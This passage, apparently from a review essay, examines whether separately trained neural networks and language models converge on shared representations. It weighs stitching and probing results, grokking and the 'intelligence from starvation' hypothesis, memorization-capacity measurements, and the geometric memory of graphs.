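A probe for positive or negative sentiment did no better than chance across model families. Next-token prediction worked well between the two Llamas, with 58.9% accuracy compared with 63.4% for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Between Gemma and Qwen, accuracy was only 4.9%, but the two models' tokens rarely matched, and the author put the maximum possible accuracy at 10.3%. The table covers only one pair of models from different families, both small, so it may exaggerate how hard it is to join models from different families in general.

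These results are hard to reconcile with the Mistral–Llama hybrid, which wrote fluent text. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are larger than the Gemma and Qwen models and similar to each other in design. Baek and colleagues also trained the stitching layer to make the hybrid predict well, whereas the maps from Gemma to Qwen were trained to reproduce Qwen's activity from Gemma's.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found that affine maps between the final vectors of separately trained models preserved performance on classification and sometimes on writing text, but only in the last one or two layers. The researchers conclude that this compatibility concerns the models' outputs and isn't evidence of shared reasoning. Models that predict the same next tokens can be expected to have final vectors that convert into one another. The result is consistent with the finding that late takeovers worked badly, because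 a map between two final layers skips no processing. But it makes shared representations in the middle layers less certain.

### Shared mechanisms

A probe that transfers between two models can't show whether they use the same information in the same way. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be correct, then applied them to other models. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, only about 3 percentage points more than always guessing the more common outcome, although they beat that baseline in 78 of 91 pairs of models.

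The researchers then removed the part of the activity that the probe relied on. In the first version of this test, only 1.5% of answers changed, but just five problems qualified, because all 14 models in the main group had to have solved them. With 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. Information that was readable across models therefore had little influence on their answers.

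All 14 models could still solve the problems in exactly the same way. A model's activity could reflect how difficult a question is, for instance, without that signal affecting its answer, and removing the signal would then change little. The experiment is best understood as a warning against assuming that a probe that transfers between models detects a mechanism they share. The same caution applies to the gender and generation information that Baek and colleagues found in several models' vectors.

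More direct evidence for shared use comes from *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* The researchers used Goldfish, a family of small models, each trained separately on one of 350 languages. They copied activity from a model of one language directly into a model of another, and the second model's predictions shifted towards the matching meaning. They fitted no map between the models, so a stitching layer could not have produced the shift. The effects were strongest in the early and middle layers. But the abstract gives no effect sizes, and the models share an architecture. If separately trained models have almost randomly rotated coordinates, it is also surprising that unconverted vectors work at all. Identical random starting values could explain this, if the Goldfish models had them.

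Researchers can also compare models by tracing the mechanism inside each one. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) did this for questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which all six of their models answered with at least 98% accuracy. They swapped activity between runs with the numbers in opposite orders to find the parts that determined the answer. In the four Qwen models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters), one or two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in a middle or late layer wrote the result into the residual stream. The two directions in which the vectors varied most separated "yes" from "no" questions only after that layer.

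In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over more components. The evidence covers only one model from each of these families, and a signal can exist outside the two main directions. Still, Baek and colleagues used the relation "greater than" to explain what an equivalent representation is. Two models could both place numbers in order along a line, and so count as equivalent under that definition, but compare the numbers by different mechanisms.

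## Does scarce capacity produce the shared representation?

Stitching and probing can't explain why separately trained networks might share a representation. Baek and colleagues' explanation, "intelligence from starvation", comes from an earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022), which Tegmark also co-wrote. Liu and colleagues studied grokking, in which networks memorize their training examples and only much later start to answer new ones correctly. They took the phrase from Darwinian evolution, where a shortage of resources drives the discovery of more efficient solutions.

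The paper's main test problem was addition. The network represents each number as a point, adds the points for the two numbers, and passes the sum to a decoder that outputs the answer. Whether the network generalizes depends on how the points are arranged. If the points for 5 and 9 add up to the same place as those for 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also get 5 + 9 right. When the points are evenly spaced on a line, this works for all pairs of numbers with the same sum.

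The researchers varied how fast the points and the decoder learned, as well as the decoder's weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights during training. They sorted the results into four phases, according to whether accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps:

| Phase | Training examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, less than 1,000 steps later |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes, but after a longer delay |
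| Memorization | Yes | No |
| Confusion | No | No |

Comprehension and grokking together form the "Goldilocks zone". A fast, capable decoder memorized the examples before the points could form a structure, while a fast but overly simple one led to confusion. A transformer learning addition modulo 53, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, generalized much earlier when weight decay was applied to the decoder. Liu and colleagues interpret weight decay as reducing the decoder's effective capacity. But learning speed also mattered, and the paper uses starvation only as an analogy.

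### The capacity experiment

Baek and colleagues looked for a Goldilocks zone of decoder size in the family-tree networks. They varied the decoder's depth, width (50 units per layer by default) and weight decay, and trained on 75% of the data. Decoders that were too small could not fit even the training pairs. Those that were too large still fit the training pairs with nearly 100% accuracy but did worse on the others. Decoders between these extremes did best, and the researchers concluded that generalization comes from having to fit the data with a limited number of weights.

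The plots are good evidence that limiting the decoder can prevent overfitting, a familiar result in machine learning. But they show only accuracy, not whether networks in the Goldilocks zone had more similar representations than networks outside it, so they don't test whether scarcity causes universality.

The amount of data also stayed the same. A large decoder might overfit only because one family provides too few pairs for its size, in which case more data could help as much as a smaller decoder.

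Baek and colleagues conjecture that starvation also occurs in language models, "presumably" because tasks compete fiercely for the model's resources rather than because its total resources are small. They did not test this, which they could have done by training a small network on a family tree alongside unrelated tasks.

### From generalization to agreement

In the starvation argument, scarcity prevents memorization, so networks have to generalize, and networks that generalize end up with equivalent representations. The last step needs separate support, because a problem can have more than one compact solution.

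Ancestry can be represented with two coordinates per person in at least two ways. One is the cone embedding. The other resembles an ordinary genealogical chart, with the founder at the top centre. Each of the founder's two children has a strip half the chart's width, each grandchild has a strip a quarter of the width, and so on. Each person is placed in the middle of their strip. One person descends from another if they are lower down and inside the other's strip. This rule guarantees transitivity because the strips are nested.

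With four generations, no affine map can turn this chart into a cone embedding. The founder's children are one generation down and a quarter of the chart's width to either side. A fixed cone wide enough to include both of them, when drawn from some grandchildren, also includes a cousin's child, who is one generation down and only three-sixteenths of the width away. Two networks could therefore both generalize perfectly, one with a cone and one with a chart, without their representations matching. Some of the Kennedy networks that failed the cone test may have found a different solution of this kind.

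In the theory of Liu and colleagues, the training data makes the solution unique. If the training set contains both 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, which are equal, the point representing 1 must lie halfway between the points for 0 and 2. With enough such constraints, the points must be evenly spaced on a line, and networks can differ only in where the line starts and in the step from one number to the next. For ten numbers, the theory predicts that even spacing becomes likely once the training set contains about 40% of the possible sums, and trained networks showed a transition at about the same fraction. The theory assumes that the decoder fits the training data and gives different outputs for different inputs, but it does not depend on a shortage of capacity.

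The choice of tasks also affects the representation. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models on seven geometric tasks about the same 5,075 cities. Different tasks led to distinctly different arrangements of the cities, but training on several tasks made the arrangements more similar, even between models with no tasks in common. A simple explanation is that fewer arrangements work for many tasks than for one.

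The starvation hypothesis also predicts that extra tasks will help, because the tasks compete for capacity. One could separate the two explanations by enlarging the network with each added task, so that it always has room to memorize everything. If the representations still converged, scarcity would not be the cause.

### How starved is a language model?

Large language models lack the capacity to memorize all their training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern and so can be predicted only by memorizing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. As the researchers added sequences, the total that a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with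 6.86 million parameters held at most about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences.

The researchers then trained models on real text. On larger datasets, the loss on unseen text began to fall only once the training data had filled the model's capacity, which took roughly 100,000 samples, depending on the model's size. Morris and colleagues offer "one theory" for this that is close to the starvation hypothesis. They suggest that a model that can't store every example separately has to share information between them. More data should help anyway, so the evidence for starvation is that the turning point depends on capacity. Unlike the family-tree experiment, this one varied both the size of the model and the amount of data. But it measured prediction, not whether models that generalize have similar representations.

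At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits. Morris and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 520 tokens for every bit of capacity, so the model could not memorize its training text even if each token carried only one bit. The capacity measurements come from models with at most about 20 million parameters, but even a tenfold error would not change this conclusion.

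A model can be short of capacity overall and still have room for the Kennedys. For a family of 30 people, a table with a yes or no for every ordered pair takes 870 bits, or the capacity of about 240 parameters. Recording one parent for each person takes about 150 bits, and every answer about ancestry in that tree follows from those records. The saving is trivial for a model with billions of parameters. It matters only if the model has to save space on everything it learns, including small and frequently mentioned families. This is possible, but the total amount of training text isn't enough to show it.

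The capacity a network needs also depends on the graph. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) reports on language models trained on synthetic knowledge graphs. The smallest model that reached the best possible reasoning loss was larger when the graph contained more facts or more types of relation. The number of logical rules made little difference. A network of a given size can therefore have too little capacity for one graph and more than enough for another.

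### Generalization with capacity to spare

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether networks generalize only when they lack the capacity to memorize. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, giving each network half of the possible pairs. For the prime 113, memorizing the training answers takes about 43,000 bits. These transformers stored about 0.785 bits per parameter, so roughly 55,000 parameters should be enough. Networks with capacities well above what memorization required still generalized at once, without memorizing first, which suggests that scarce capacity is not the only cause of generalization.

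Song and Ye explain this by whether a network memorizes or generalizes faster. To time memorization separately, they trained the same networks on random answers containing the same amount of information. Memorization was much slower when the data took up a larger share of the network's capacity. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data at a 10% share and about 3,100 at 50%. Small networks therefore generalize before they can memorize. As networks get larger, memorization speeds up more than generalization does and eventually happens first, which produces grokking.

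The size at which the two speeds were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began. Across ten primes, the rank correlation between these sizes was 0.988, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. The relative speeds also explain why grokking became rare for large primes, for which memorization may never be consistently faster.

These results support a weaker version of the starvation hypothesis, in which limited capacity slows memorization without making it impossible. The larger networks are harder to explain even with this version, because they had enough capacity to memorize the training data, did so, and later generalized.

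The large family-tree decoders, by contrast, overfitted. Short training may be part of the reason. Baek and colleagues trained their main family-tree networks for 3,000 steps, while Liu and colleagues allowed up to 100,000. If the Goldilocks runs also lasted only 3,000 steps, some of the large decoders might have generalized with more training.

### Geometry when a lookup table fits

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, examined networks that had enough capacity for a lookup table. They trained the networks to memorize which nodes of a graph are directly connected. There are two simple ways to do this. In a lookup table, each node *u* has an arbitrary vector φ(u), and a separate matrix W stores the connections:

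score(u, v) = φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v)

In a geometric memory, the arrangement of the vectors stores the connections:

score(u, v) = φ(u) · φ(v)

A high score means the network treats *u* and *v* as connected. In a geometric memory, nodes several steps apart can also have similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training. The vectors in a lookup table are arbitrary, so they don't encode these multi-step relationships.

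The main test graph consisted of separate paths leading out from one root. The network was given the last node of a path and had to output the first node after the root. With a lookup table, this takes a chain of up to ten lookups, which is very hard to learn from the final answer alone. But the networks succeeded on paths they had not seen as a whole, with up to 100% accuracy and on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Nodes at the two ends of the same path had similar vectors, which reduced the long chain to a single comparison. This geometry appeared even in networks trained only on individual connections.

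A shortage of capacity can't easily explain the result. The vectors had about 400 numbers each, and a layer with 400² weights can store about 160,000 associations. A graph of this kind with 50,000 nodes has only about 100,000 associations to store, counting both directions. On small graphs, the researchers also turned off weight decay and dropout (the random disabling of units during training), and wide networks still developed a geometry. When the researchers froze the node vectors and changed nothing else, the networks learned a lookup table instead, so they had enough capacity for one.

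Training also found the lookup table more easily. In wide networks on a small graph, the table formed in 2 training steps, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry saved little space, because the table was at most twice as complex on sparse graphs like these. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore reject the simple versions of the argument that networks learn geometry because it is more compact.

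Their partial explanation is a "spectral bias". The graph can be written as a matrix A, with a 1 for each connected pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of values across the nodes that multiplication by A only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A^ℓ, which counts the routes of ℓ steps between any two nodes, has the same eigenvectors, but each eigenvalue is raised to the power ℓ. If two patterns have eigenvalues of 2 and 1, the first is 1,024 times as strong as the second after ten steps. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore dominate over many steps, and they capture large-scale structure, such as which branch a node belongs to.

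The researchers trained a simple two-layer network on individual connections, using the same kind of loss as language models. Training gradually filtered out the lower eigenvectors and left a few top ones. Their analysis uses a matrix closely related to A that also accounts for each node's number of connections. The filtering happened even though each node's vector had 100 numbers, far more than the graph had nodes, so the network did not need to compress.

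If the same bias operates in larger networks, it could lead them to a shared representation without starvation. The eigenvectors depend on the graph, so different networks that learn it would tend towards the same geometry, apart from differences such as rotation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found similar geometries in transformers, simple feed-forward networks and Mamba, a sequence model without attention. *When Representations Align* also offers a theory of why different architectures learn similar representations, and it applies to large, flexible networks.

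The spectral account is incomplete, as the paper's title indicates. The two-layer network can't build an ordinary lookup table, so its behaviour doesn't explain why deeper networks that can build one learn a geometric representation instead. The transformers' geometry was also less tidy, and the researchers suspect this is because transformers partly use lookup as well. All the experiments used artificial graphs and small or medium-sized models.

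Defenders of the starvation hypothesis can reply that scarcity may be sufficient for a shared geometry without being necessary. But if the geometry also forms when capacity is plentiful, finding it in a language model is not evidence that scarcity produced it. Scarcity could also matter more for family trees than for the test graphs. Family trees are highly redundant, as the difference between 870 and 150 bits shows, while no connection in the test graphs follows from the others, so a network can't save much capacity there by finding a rule.

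### Do larger models agree more?

A larger network has more spare capacity on a fixed task, so if starvation causes convergence, larger networks should have less similar representations once they can easily memorize the data. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that they will have more similar ones. Yao and Feucht list three explanations that Huh and colleagues give for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find a shared representation, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions, more strongly as they grow. The third directly conflicts with the starvation hypothesis because it means extra capacity makes a simple solution more likely.

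The two views conflict less in practice, because even very large language models have too little capacity to memorize their training text. A model with 70 billion parameters could store 252 billion bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. With the same 15 trillion training tokens, it would have one bit for every 60 tokens, compared with one for every 520 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The hypothesis doesn't specify how scarce capacity must be to produce a shared representation.

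Agreement could also rise with size and then fall. Nothing pushes networks that are too small to learn a task to converge, so extra capacity might increase agreement at first and reduce it only when memorization is easy. This would fit a finding by Huh and colleagues that vision models which do well across many tasks have similar representations, while those of weaker models vary more. The trend with size may also be partly an artefact of the measurement bias that the EPFL team found.

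Researchers could test the two hypotheses by training several networks of each size on the same data and comparing only those that generalize equally well. If starvation drives convergence, agreement between the networks' representations should fall once they have ample capacity to memorize the data, whereas it should keep rising with size if larger networks are more strongly biased toward simple solutions.
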